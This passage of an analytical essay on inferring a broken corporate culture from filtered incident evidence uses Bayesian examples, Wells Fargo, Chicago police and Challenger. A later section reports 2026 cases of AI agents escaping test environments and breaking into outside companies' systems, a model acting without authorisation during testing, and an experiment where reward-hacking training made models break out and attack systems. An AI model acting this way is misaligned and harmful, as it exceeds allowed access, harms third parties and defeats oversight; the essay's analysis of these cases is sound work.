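Journalists uncovered 17 of the frauds in the 2009 study, and 15 of those stories came from four publications, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *Business Week* and *Fortune*. When the economists weighted the cases by the size of fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose from 13% to 24%. They concluded that the press can't effectively monitor smaller companies or smaller and more technical violations.

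Fame can therefore reverse the conclusion drawn from a count of incidents. In the earlier Poisson example, five known incidents gave a likelihood ratio of 4.3 when the expected number at an ordinary company was two. If fame doubles the detection rate, the expected number rises to four and the ratio falls to 0.59.

Scrutiny also changes over time. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, called in late 2026 for more staff objections, investigative journalism and advocacy aimed at AI companies. If he gets them, the number of known incidents will probably rise even if the companies behave no worse, so it won't be fair to compare the new total with that of two years earlier. Exposure may also improve conduct. According to *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting (2017)*, companies facing whistleblower allegations misreported their finances less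 than comparable companies for at least two years afterwards. A company with a recent scandal may therefore behave better today than its record suggests.

Lawsuits create a different imbalance, because they can open one company's files and leave its rivals' closed. Among a million internal messages at almost any company, somebody will have joked about a customer or brushed off a warning. If a court has published Corran's messages but its competitor has never had to hand any over, a critic who compares the two is comparing Corran's private remarks with the competitor's press releases. She should compare Corran with companies whose files a court has also opened.

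People who compile lists of incidents also choose which ones to include. Suppose a hostile compiler publishes the ten worst stories he can find about each company he dislikes. He could find ten for any large company, so the length of the list has a likelihood ratio of 1. The severity of the stories still matters. If the tenth-worst story about Corran is a falsified test log, and the tenth-worst about a typical competitor is an unpaid invoice, that is strong evidence against Corran. If the compiler has searched hard for years and found no falsified log, that is evidence in the company's favor. When the compiler is friendly, such as the company's press office, omissions are almost no evidence, but an embarrassing item is probably true.

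### Silence that a company buys

Some companies pay departing employees to promise not to criticise them. These non-disparagement terms, which OpenAI's exit agreements contained until 2024, mainly stop former staff from criticising the company to the press. An American securities rule forbids companies to stop staff from reporting possible violations of securities law to the SEC. Some agreements also forbid signatories to mention that the agreement exists.

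Suppose that ten of the people who leave Corran in a given year know of misconduct if its culture is broken, but only one does if its culture is sound. Each of them independently has a 10% chance of speaking publicly. The chance that nobody speaks is then 35% (0.9¹⁰) if the culture is broken and 90% if it is sound. A year in which nobody speaks therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.39, and should lower a critic's probability that the culture is broken from 20% to 9%.

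Suppose former staff would lose valuable shares by speaking, which cuts each one's chance of doing so to 1%. The probability of a quiet year is then 90% if the culture is broken and 99% if it isn't. The ratio is 0.91, so the critic's belief that the culture is broken falls only to 19%. She can't treat the absence of complaints as reassuring unless she knows that former staff are free to complain. Terms that penalize speaking are only modest evidence of misconduct, because many ordinary companies use them to avoid arguments with former staff.

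### Duties to report incidents

If the law requires every company to report the same kinds of incident, which ones become public depends less on who happens to be watching. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

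The definition is narrow. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model, but in both cases only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Broken promises and retaliatory dismissals don't count, and an agent that escapes from a test without hurting anyone may not either.

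The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. Each year from 2027, the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, so state officials will be able to compare companies but outsiders won't.

Such duties also change the counts. Dyck and colleagues found in a 2009 study that auditors' share of externally detected frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron scandal and a stricter auditing standard in 2002. They found no evidence that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron, had any effect. SB 53 protects whistleblowers too, and it requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the law's effect on what staff report is still unknown.

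State requirements that AI companies report incidents may not last. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have barred states from imposing them. He writes that the company has since said it will rewrite the parts that override state law.

### The rule for filtered evidence

A critic's evidence is that she heard of an incident, which is different from the incident having happened. She should ask how probable it is that she would have heard this if the company were ordinary, and how probable it is if the culture is broken. The likelihood ratio has two parts:

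ratio for hearing of it = ratio for the incident × (share that becomes known if the culture is broken / share that becomes known if it is sound)

In the earlier example, managers ignore a written safety commitment at 60% of broken companies and 30% of sound ones. Suppose sound companies admit 50% of these cases unprompted and another 10% leak, while broken companies admit only 5% and another 15% leak. If the critic starts with a 20% belief that Corran's culture is broken, they should update as follows.

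| What the critic hears | Probability if the culture is broken | Probability if it is sound | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corran admits it unprompted | 3% | 15% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Somebody leaks it | 9% | 3% | 3 | 43% |
| Nothing | 88% | 82% | 1.07 | 21% |

If the critic ignored the filter, she would use only the incident's ratio of 2 and raise her belief to 33% in either of the first two cases. The admission should instead lower her belief, even though it confirms that managers ignored the commitment, because on these figures a broken company would nearly always have hidden the incident.

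The result depends on the invented figures. If sound companies hide their lapses as readily as broken ones do, the ratio for an admission is 2 again. Corran could also confess to trivial lapses to exploit a critic who gives credit for every confession. An admission deserves credit only if it harmed the company and the company could have avoided making it. If Corran owned up because a reporter had called that morning, the admission should count as a leak. The economists likewise credited the whistleblower when the threat of exposure had apparently forced a company to confess.

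### Eighty events and none

Suppose Oriel, an imaginary AI laboratory, publicly reports that it lost control of its AI agents 80 times during a year of testing. Its rival, Marlow, has reported no such events. Newspapers would probably call Oriel the more dangerous company.

Suppose a careful laboratory of this kind would have about 100 such events in a year, and a careless one about 200. Oriel's figure of 80 is what we would expect from a careful laboratory that notices and publishes 80% of its events, or from a careless one that notices and publishes 40%. The probability of exactly 80 published events is 4.5% in both cases. Unless the critic has some idea which reporting rate is more likely, the figure has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

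Marlow's lack of published events is almost certainly not luck. Even a careful laboratory that published only 5% of its 100 events would publish none in less than 1% of years. Marlow may not be looking for such events, may be keeping quiet about them, or may count only those in which an agent reached an outside network. If 40% of careful laboratories and 80% of careless ones publish nothing, Marlow's silence is twice as likely if it is careless. If the company's lawyers decide what to publish without regard to how careful the engineers are, its silence is equally likely either way. But if Marlow ran 1,000 tests while Oriel ran 100,000, even a careful Marlow would expect only one event, so publishing none would be unremarkable.

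Oriel may deserve some credit for publishing the figure. It would deserve more if it volunteered it than if it gave the figure to an investigator, as OpenAI did with its count of more than 80.

To rank the two laboratories, an outsider would need someone to check their records independently, as Edmondson's investigators did with the charts. Suppose each laboratory ran 100,000 tests, and auditors examine the records of 10,000 from each, chosen at random. At Oriel they find ten events, eight of which Oriel had already logged and published. That suggests Oriel catches about 80% of its events and had about 100 in all. At Marlow they find 20, none of them in its logs. Marlow now looks twice as likely to lose control of its agents and much worse at noticing when it does. The difference in rates could still be luck. If the true rates were equal, Marlow would have at least 20 of the 30 events about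 one time in 20.

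## Other causes that can produce the same incidents

An audit might show that Marlow loses control of its agents twice as often as Oriel, but it wouldn't explain why. Marlow's engineers may have careless norms. The company may instead have one reckless team leader, a bonus for finishing tests early, software that nobody fully understands, or a contractor that makes the same mistake at every laboratory. The earlier calculations grouped these alternatives as "not broken", even though each leads to different expectations.

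| Cause | Where the incidents would occur | What would probably stop them |
|---|---|---|
| A few individuals | Around the same people, even after they change teams | Removing those people |
| Incentives set from above | Wherever the target or bonus applies, mostly among people about to miss it | Changing the incentive |
| Complex technology | Wherever parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, including at careful companies | Simpler systems, or less of the dangerous work |
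| Conditions across the industry | At several companies at about the same time | A change that affects all of them, such as a new law |
| A broken culture | In any group that shares the norm, whatever its targets or tools | A slow change in what colleagues expect of each other |

The causes can also combine, for example when a race between companies leads executives to set a reckless target.

### How much depends on a few individuals

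Companies in a scandal often blame a few bad apples. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a meta-analysis of more than 30 years of research on unethical choices, compared that explanation with two others. The apples are individuals, the barrels are the organisations where they work, and the cases are features of the decision itself, such as how much harm it would do.

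All three mattered, but character mattered less than the phrase "bad apple" suggests. Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, was among the personality traits most strongly linked to unethical choices, yet the correlation was a little under 0.3, which accounts for less than 9% of the variation between people. Once the researchers allowed for other influences, having a code of conduct made no detectable difference, but enforcing one did.

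Much of the underlying research asked people what they would do in an imagined situation, so the correlations may not hold exactly for real misconduct. They are also averages over many workplaces, so they can't show what caused the misconduct at one company.

Police complaints are a more direct test, because a department can remove the officers who attract the most. *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated* (Chalfin and Kaplan, 2020) studied 2,566 complaints about the use of force by 11,283 Chicago officers over five years. The worst 2% of officers accounted for 26% of the complaints. Some concentration would appear even if complaints fell at random, because there was fewer than one complaint for every four officers and most officers would have had none. The 26% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the department had a small group of violent officers.

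Chalfin and Kaplan tested how much of the concentration was luck by simulating a random assignment of the same complaints to the officers. In the simulation, the 2% of officers with the most complaints received 18% of them. Officers in the top 2% were 17 times as likely as the rest to draw a complaint in the real records and 11 times as likely in the simulation, so the real concentration was only about 1.6 times what luck would produce.

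Researchers also estimated the effect of replacing the worst police officers. They ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by the complaints they received in their first 18 months, then simulated replacing the top 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking. Complaints about force over the next ten years would have fallen by just 6%. Ranking officers on their first five years instead would have raised the reduction to 16%, according to Freethink's *It's not enough to remove "bad apples" from police forces*. Officers at the 90th percentile were not so different from the rest. They went on to receive 2.76 complaints each in ten years, compared with 1.67 for the median officer.

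A few Chicago police officers were much worse than their colleagues, but most of the city's payout costs still came from everyone else. According to the American Economic Association, the worst 1% of officers by civilian allegations generated almost five times as many payouts in civil rights lawsuits, and replacing those 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city over $6 million between 2009 and 2014. *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, reports that the city paid nearly $50 million a year over that period, so the saving would have been about 2% of the total.

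Chalfin and Kaplan counted only the effect of removing people. Dismissals may also deter the colleagues who stay from misconduct, in which case the 6% understates their effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, since some are unfounded and many victims never file one.

The same illusion arises at companies. If six of Corran's 20,000 employees backdated contracts, then 0.03% of the staff did all of the backdating, even if every employee had been equally likely to do it. So we learn almost nothing when a press office says "a tiny minority" was responsible. Corran would have a better case if the same six people had offended repeatedly in different jobs, or if the backdating had ended when they left.

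### Wells Fargo's 5,300 dismissals

The American bank Wells Fargo dismissed far more people, about 5,300 by September 2016, for breaking its sales rules. Staff in its branches had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank's independent directors then commissioned an investigation, in which a law firm held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

In Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the directors concluded that managers had confused effect with cause by dismissing offenders without asking why they had offended. The directors traced the misconduct to sales goals that rose every year. As the goals became harder to meet, more customers left their new accounts empty, presumably because some had never wanted them. The share of new accounts with more than a token deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Allegations and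 dismissals rose from 2007 until late 2013, when a newspaper exposed the misconduct in Los Angeles.

After that, the bank paid more attention to the problem and raised its goals more slowly. Allegations fell, and the share of accounts with real deposits passed 95% by 2016. This fits the incentive explanation, but the bank tightened its supervision at the same time, so the goals may not have been the only cause.

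The directors blamed both culture and incentives. They identified the root cause as the "distortion of the Community Bank's sales culture and performance management system" (the Community Bank was the division that ran the branches). *With the Benefit of Hindsight* (Kohn and Marcogliese, 2017) also lists the sales culture, the incentive pay and the autonomy of the business units together.

The branch staff and their leaders are best considered separately. The employees who opened false accounts mostly blamed sales pressure, and less often their pay. Some managers phoned subordinates several times a day to check on sales, and people who missed their goals could lose their jobs. The practice receded within about two years of the bank easing the pressure, and it should have changed more slowly if the staff had thought false accounts were normal. On the definition used here, the staff's conduct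 came mainly from incentives.

The leaders' conduct looks more cultural. Regional managers complained for years that the goals were unrealistic, but the division's senior leaders kept the goals and tolerated low-quality accounts as an unavoidable by-product of selling. They also disliked bad news, and even senior colleagues were often afraid to disagree with them. Outside the division, the bank's risk and legal departments deferred to whoever ran a business, following a motto that managers should run it "like you own it". The risk department's deference didn't come from a bonus formula, so a memo about bonuses wouldn't have fixed it. The chief executive, John Stumpf, was an optimist, according to the directors, and always blamed the trouble on a few bad employees.

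The directors had their own reputations to protect. They wrote that management had not told them about the 5,300 dismissals until the bank settled with the authorities, which places most of the blame below the board. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report failed to identify the root causes. Still, the deposit figures came from a forensic firm with direct access to the bank's systems, and they don't depend on whom the directors wanted to blame.

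For a customer choosing a bank in 2012, it made no difference whether incentives or norms caused the false accounts at Wells Fargo, because either would have produced more of them. The distinction mattered once the bank abolished its sales goals in September 2016. If the goals were the only cause, the rest of the bank should not have had similar problems. In 2018, American regulators fined Wells Fargo $1 billion over car insurance that borrowers didn't need and improper mortgage fees. A habit of deferring to each business explains those practices much better than branch sales goals do. But much of that conduct predated the reforms, so the fine doesn't show that the reforms failed.

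### Attribution error

Stumpf's answer was an extreme case of attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's conduct by their character and overlook their situation. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate each writer's real opinion. Even students who knew that the writer had been assigned a side tended to think that writers of pro-Castro essays favoured Castro.

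Psychologists disagree about how general the tendency is. Bertram Malle (2006) combined 173 studies of a related claim, that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. He found almost no difference on average, but the difference did appear when the behaviour was bad, so observers are most likely to make the mistake when they are explaining misconduct.

A critic who blames Wells Fargo instead of its tellers may still be making the same error, because "the company is rotten" is also an explanation by character and comes to mind as easily as "the teller is dishonest". People inside a company tend to err in the opposite direction, by blaming its failures on competitors, contractors or the difficulty of the work. A likelihood ratio corrects for both habits, provided the critic imagines the sound company under the same targets and deadlines.

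### When misconduct pays

Executives may also commit misconduct because it is profitable. Suppose Corran could earn $10 million by overcharging hospitals, with a one-in-three chance that regulators would notice and fine it $15 million. The expected fine is $5 million, so overcharging would earn Corran $5 million on average. The fine would have to exceed $30 million for overcharging to lose money on average.

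Regulators could try fining the manager instead. If she owns 1% of Corran, her share of that expected profit is $50,000, and an expected personal fine of $100,000 should deter her. But shareholders who want the profit could raise her stake to 3% and cut her salary to match. Her share would then be $150,000, so the fine would no longer deter her.

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, model a manager who divides a company's resources between an activity that benefits society and one that harms it, while shareholders design her pay to maximise profit after fines. They prove that adjusting her pay can undo much or even all of the effect of a larger fine. Discounts on fines for companies that confess can also increase the total harm, because the prospect of a discount makes the misconduct more profitable until the company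 confesses. This is another reason for a critic to be wary of admissions that carry little penalty for the company.

A company of this kind would look much like one with a broken culture, since its misconduct would be deliberate and continue after each fine. Unlike misconduct caused by a broken culture, though, it should stop as soon as it becomes unprofitable. According to the Associated Press, when Bonta sued OpenAI, he asked the court to make the company give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. That remedy would affect the incentive directly and the company's norms only indirectly.

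Admati and colleagues assume that penalties are too weak to deter misconduct, and they don't estimate how many companies are in that position. The manager in their model doesn't need any particular beliefs, but a real manager has to be willing to overcharge a hospital. If everyone at Corran treats a fine as one more business expense, that attitude has become a norm, and the company may have a broken culture as well as weak penalties.

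### Slow drift and normal accidents

Disasters can happen without anybody intending harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in cold weather. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they studied the damage and found a reason to consider it tolerable. The shuttle kept returning safely, and they accepted more damage over time.

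This is the normalisation of deviance, as in the earlier example of a company's first broken promise. Vaughan had expected to find that managers knowingly broke the rules, but concluded that they had mostly followed them. By the time of the launch, the accepted rules allowed something that would have alarmed the same people years earlier.

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), drawing partly on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults can interact in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each step follows so closely on the last that nobody has time to intervene. In a system with both features, a few trivial failures will eventually combine into a disaster, even if the staff are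 competent and well managed. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

Vaughan's theory predicts that similar warnings came before the accident, that somebody explained each one away, and that the company tolerated more as the years passed. Perrow's theory predicts that the accident came from a combination of faults that no one had connected before. If Vaughan is right about a company, it could have avoided the accident by reconsidering its old exceptions, and a rival that did so should have fewer accidents. If Perrow is right, rivals with the same technology should have accidents too, roughly in proportion to how much they use it.

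Vaughan's drift is a form of cultural failure, although it may involve no culpable decision and therefore no misconduct. Perrow's theory is the real alternative to a cultural explanation. Perrow didn't think his theory fitted Challenger, where engineers had objected to the launch the night before and managers had overruled them. He thought Vaughan had mistaken an exercise of power for culture.

Finding an ignored warning after an accident isn't enough to confirm Vaughan's account. If a laboratory's staff log 200 worries a year and managers set aside 190 of them, one of the 190 will probably fit whatever goes wrong. Investigators would need to know whether managers took this warning less seriously than they would have five years earlier.

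### AI agents in other companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that during tests of hacking ability, their models had broken into computer systems outside the test.

| Company | What happened | How it came to light | Was the contractor Irregular involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Agents escaped a sealed test environment and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI noticed only after the intrusion was over, and announced it on 21 July | Separate from Irregular's error |
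| OpenAI (second case) | A model hacked a website with the same name as its fictional target | OpenAI disclosed it in a blog post | Yes |
| Anthropic | Three models entered the systems of three organisations, beginning in April | Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement, and published the result on 30 July | Yes |
| Meta | A model exploited a weakness in an outside service | Meta disclosed it on 5 August | Yes |

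Some of these details come from Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), which adds that OpenAI's agent entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a technology company in New York. Meta did not name the company its model breached or say when the breach happened. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta's disclosure increased concern about whether developers can contain their models.

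In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an environment that the company had sealed. In the other cases, no breakout was needed, because the test machines had a working internet connection that the companies thought was closed.

### One contractor at three companies

Irregular is an Israeli start-up with roughly 45 employees that tests models for leading AI companies before release, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* A mistake in Irregular's test settings gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta access to the internet. In the case the article describes in most detail, Irregular's engineers had also made up a company name for the exercise without noticing that a real website had the same name.

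Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" because they stem from a single test scenario. If so, a critic who lists Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI's second case as three pieces of evidence about the industry is counting one contractor's mistake three times.

But the claim is too strong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its three incidents involved three different scenarios, only one of which had the shared name. All three had the open connection. Irregular gives no total, and The Record noticed that the firm called the cases one issue, then two paragraphs later linked internet access to many incidents at multiple organisations. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined to say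 whether the flaw had affected other clients. So a laboratory that disclosed nothing that summer may have had the same problem.

Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 test runs. A laboratory that ran a tenth as many tests in the same environment would probably have found none, even if it was no more careful.

### What the contractor's mistake leaves unexplained

The shared mistake explains why the connection was open, but not why the companies failed to notice. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access without checking whether this was true. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and that its push to tighten security that spring had overlooked tests run by third parties. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April, but when staff began looking on 23 July,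 they found all three by the next day.

A careless norm could lead people to leave a two-day check undone for three months, but so could ordinary haste or an honest assumption that the contractor had checked. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said many security specialists would regard Anthropic's safeguards as "sloppy". They also quote Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, who pointed out that Anthropic found the intrusions because it started looking.

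Competition across the industry can also cause rushed testing. Irregular says its tests usually have to finish within 48 to 72 hours, and that each involves thousands of simulations. If every laboratory tests on that schedule because its rivals do, a company that wanted to be more careful would have to launch later than the others. But executives at each company still choose whether to accept the schedule.

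OpenAI itself has more to explain, because no contractor had opened the connection. According to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), OpenAI's own account exposes significant gaps in monitoring and governance, with staff missing warning signs of suspicious behaviour by the agents. Vaughan's theory would fit well if those signs resembled earlier ones that had turned out to be harmless, while Perrow's would fit well if they were ordinary noise that looks ominous only in retrospect.

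### Does it happen to everyone?

The technology itself seems to be part of the cause of these incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Pusateri, answered California's lawsuit by saying that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support him to some extent. A case at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, supports him further. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a contractor's mistake can't explain what it did, and the institute isn't racing to launch a product.

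But people at the laboratories make that technology, and Anthropic has evidence that the way they train it affects how it behaves. It deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where the model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests afterwards, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and simulations may not match real attacks. If the result holds, though, a laboratory that filters out such environments should have fewer intrusions, which counts against the view that intrusions are inevitable.

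Anthropic also says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid alarms. The cause might be too few reviewers, a race to release models, or a habit of assuming alarms are false. Anthropic first described the July cases as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with its models' behaviour. A month later it also named two faults in the models, namely reasoning their way to convenient conclusions and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

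Anthropic had argued in July that its incidents were different from OpenAI's. It had found them in its own records, its models had used an open connection, and the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a motive to stress the contrast, but the first two differences are factual, and OpenAI could dispute them if they were wrong. On the third, Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three cases. Pusateri's reply is therefore strong if the "challenge" is that models under test sometimes attack real targets, but much weaker if it is keeping them inside a sealed environment and noticing when they leave, because the cases at Anthropic and Meta did not test that.

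A calculation shows how much a rival's incidents should matter. Suppose Oriel's agents enter an outside system, and a critic doesn't know how hard this is to prevent. If prevention is hard, the same kind of incident will happen within a year at 80% of careful laboratories and 90% of careless ones. If prevention is easy, the figures are 10% and 60%. She thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Oriel is careless.

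| What the critic learns | Belief that Oriel is careless |
|---|---|
| Oriel had an intrusion | 29% |
| One rival had one too, independently | 24% |
| Two rivals had one too, independently | 22% |
| Two rivals had one too, and all three laboratories share the same norms | 32% |

In the second and third rows, the rivals' incidents make it more likely that such intrusions are hard to prevent, which partly excuses Oriel. If both rivals had used the same contractor, she should count the two incidents as one at most and stay near 24%. If the contractor had left the connection open, the incidents would be weak evidence of how hard it is to contain agents in a sealed environment, and she should stay near 29%.

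The last row uses the same three incidents but assumes that the laboratories are either all careful or all careless. Her belief rises above 29%, because three intrusions are more likely in a careless industry than in a careful one. AI companies recruit from one another and compete to release similar products, so their norms are unlikely to be fully independent. The more alike she thinks the laboratories are, the less Pusateri's comparison should reassure her.

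## Evidence that separates a broken culture from its rivals

A critic may be sure that Oriel is careless without knowing whether its norms are the reason. To find out, she needs evidence that is likely if the culture is broken and unlikely if something else caused the incidents. The table lists six kinds. For each possible cause, it gives invented probabilities that an investigator would find each kind at a company with several known incidents.

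| Evidence | Broken culture | A few individuals | Incentives | Complex technology | Industry conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same failure happened again after a warning | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten or more people hid misconduct | 30% | 3% | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Managers punished people who objected | 50% | 20% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| The company promoted those responsible | 50% | 15% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
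| The same lapse occurred in unrelated teams, or after most staff had changed | 60% | 2% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Insiders separately described the same norm | 60% | 10% | 25% | 5% | 25% |

Suppose the critic initially assigns a 20% probability to a broken culture as the cause of the incidents, 15% to a few individuals, 25% to incentives, 20% to complex technology and 20% to industry conditions. She then learns that the company promoted the culprits. Multiplying each prior by the figure in its column and rescaling the results to total 100% gives 33% for a broken culture and 41% for incentives. Both have become more likely, but the promotions don't help her choose between them.

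If she also learns that the same lapse occurred in teams with no boss, target or software in common, her belief in a broken culture rises to 68% and her belief in the incentives explanation falls to 14%. This assumes that the two discoveries are conditionally independent.

### The same failure after a warning

Suppose a hospital warns Corran about the software fault that mixes up patients' allergies, and the fault returns six months later. The people who received the warning may have ignored it, but the fault could easily return in a sound culture too if a bonus still rewards early releases or engineers tried to fix it and failed. At Wells Fargo, dismissals didn't stop employees from opening false accounts while the sales goals kept rising.

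Corran's actions between the two failures are better evidence than the second failure itself. Suppose a fault returns within a year 30% of the time after a sincere repair and 70% of the time if nobody tries to fix it. A return is then 2.3 times as likely without a repair attempt. Three returns after three warnings would give a ratio of about 13 if they were independent, but a fault that competent engineers have twice failed to fix is probably a hard one, so the third return adds less evidence.

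An outsider can sometimes use dates to check whether a company repeated a mistake after a warning. Regulators' notices, court filings and the company's own incident reports often name a change that the company promised to make, and the outsider can look for evidence that it happened. A later failure repeats the mistake only if the change that the warning called for would have prevented it. A stolen laptop and a software fault are both privacy failures, but no lesson from the theft would have prevented the fault.

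### Concealment that needs many people

Silence about misconduct is stronger evidence of a broken culture when more people knew what happened. Suppose each person who learns of misconduct has a 30% chance of reporting it within a year in a sound culture, but only a 5% chance in a broken one. If three people know, the chance that all of them stay silent for the year is 34% in the sound culture and 86% in the broken one, a ratio of 2.5. If ten people know, the chances are 2.8% and 60%, a ratio of 21.

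The second ratio is that high only if the ten people decide separately. If one executive ordered them all to say nothing, their silence is mostly evidence about the executive. Or each of them might have assumed that someone else had already reported the misconduct.

Knowing who gained from the silence helps separate these explanations. A sales bonus gives salespeople a reason to hide a backdated contract, but not the lawyers and personnel staff who also saw it. If they also kept quiet, a norm explains the silence better than the bonus does. Complex technology and industry competition give people at one company little reason to conceal anything, apart from the fear of lawsuits.

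Outsiders usually learn who knew about misconduct from court documents that list the recipients of a message. But a recipient may not have read the message or understood what it implied. Some secrecy is also proper. An AI company whose agents escape through an unknown software flaw should tell the software's maker before the public, because criminals could also use the flaw.

The hardest problem is that outsiders hear only about concealment that failed, so a company where someone always ends up talking may look worse than one where nobody does.

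### What happens to people who object

*An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* explains that the American nuclear regulator calls a workplace a safety conscious work environment if people there can raise safety concerns with their managers or with the regulator without fear of retaliation. It is hard to find out whether a company has such an environment, because employers rarely admit to retaliation.

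Nancy Kymn Harvin was in charge of organisational development at three nuclear reactors in New Jersey until her employer, PSEG, dismissed her in March 2003. She said PSEG dismissed her for demanding action on employees' safety concerns. ISHN's *More safety culture problems in nuke industry* quotes a company spokesman as saying she left "as part of a larger reorganization" that eliminated her post. An outsider can't tell from these statements alone which explanation is right. It would help to know whether the reorganisation also removed people who had raised no concerns, and whether someone else soon took over Harvin's duties under a different title.

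A single claim of retaliation is weak evidence of a broken culture, because about half of the American employees who report misconduct say they faced retaliation for it. Observers still tend to read a lot into one claim. Gündemir, Does and Shih ran four studies of sexual harassment claims, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *#MeToo*, and found that people tended to see a claim as a symptom of a culture hostile to women, not just as one person's misconduct.

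Rates are more useful than single cases. Suppose ten people at Corran raised serious objections last year, and three have since left. If objectors leave at the same 12% annual rate as comparable staff, exactly three of the ten would leave 8% of the time. If Corran drives out objectors so that 40% of them leave, exactly three would leave 21% of the time. Three departures are therefore only about 2.5 times as likely if Corran drives out objectors. Even that ratio assumes that objectors would otherwise be as likely to stay as anyone else, but some people object because they are already unhappy and on their way out.

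Any company can have a vindictive manager who punishes an objector, so the response of the people above that manager is better evidence of the company's norms. If a personnel director investigates and reverses the decision, the company has corrected its own misconduct, but if three levels of management each decline to look at it, blaming one individual becomes less plausible. A bonus can also turn colleagues against someone whose doubts delay a launch, but if the bonus is the cause, they should stop punishing her once it is gone.

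Outsiders learn about employees who object from lawsuits, official complaints and the employees themselves. They almost never hear about an engineer whose manager thanked her for delaying a launch by a week, so the public record overstates how badly companies treat objectors.

### Who gets promoted afterwards

If Corran promotes a manager before anyone knows that she backdated contracts, it is rewarding her sales figures, as one would expect from a badly designed incentive. If it promotes her after an investigator has confirmed the backdating, her bosses knew and didn't much mind. A formula can pay a bonus automatically, but somebody has to choose whom to promote, so a promotion after the finding is better evidence of a norm than a bonus after it.

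Culprits can be promoted by chance. If Corran promotes 15% of its managers each year regardless of their conduct, there is a 28% chance that at least one of two guilty managers will be promoted within a year. A culprit may also have earned a promotion through unrelated work, and a payment to get rid of a guilty executive can look like a reward.

A lack of punishment is weaker evidence of a broken culture than critics often think. An accident caused by complex technology may have no culprit, and Reason estimates that few of the actions behind aviation accidents are culpable. Dismissals can also mislead. Wells Fargo fired thousands of branch staff while the leaders who set their goals stayed in charge, so the critic should look at what happened to the most senior person who knew, not at how many juniors lost their jobs.

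Listed companies publish what they pay their top executives. Private AI laboratories generally don't, so an outsider has to piece together careers from announcements and online profiles, and won't learn most of what people were paid.

### Unrelated teams and new staff

Misconduct in unrelated departments is the strongest evidence against blaming a few bad individuals, who can't be in every department. It also counts against incentives as the cause if the teams have different targets, and against faulty technology if they use different tools. Whether the departments are really unrelated needs checking, because the same executive may set the deadlines for two that look separate on an organisation chart.

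A company as large as Corran will have incidents in almost every department even if its culture is sound. Incidents in many departments are therefore weak evidence of a broken culture unless they are of the same kind, such as engineers, accountants and salespeople all altering dates on records.

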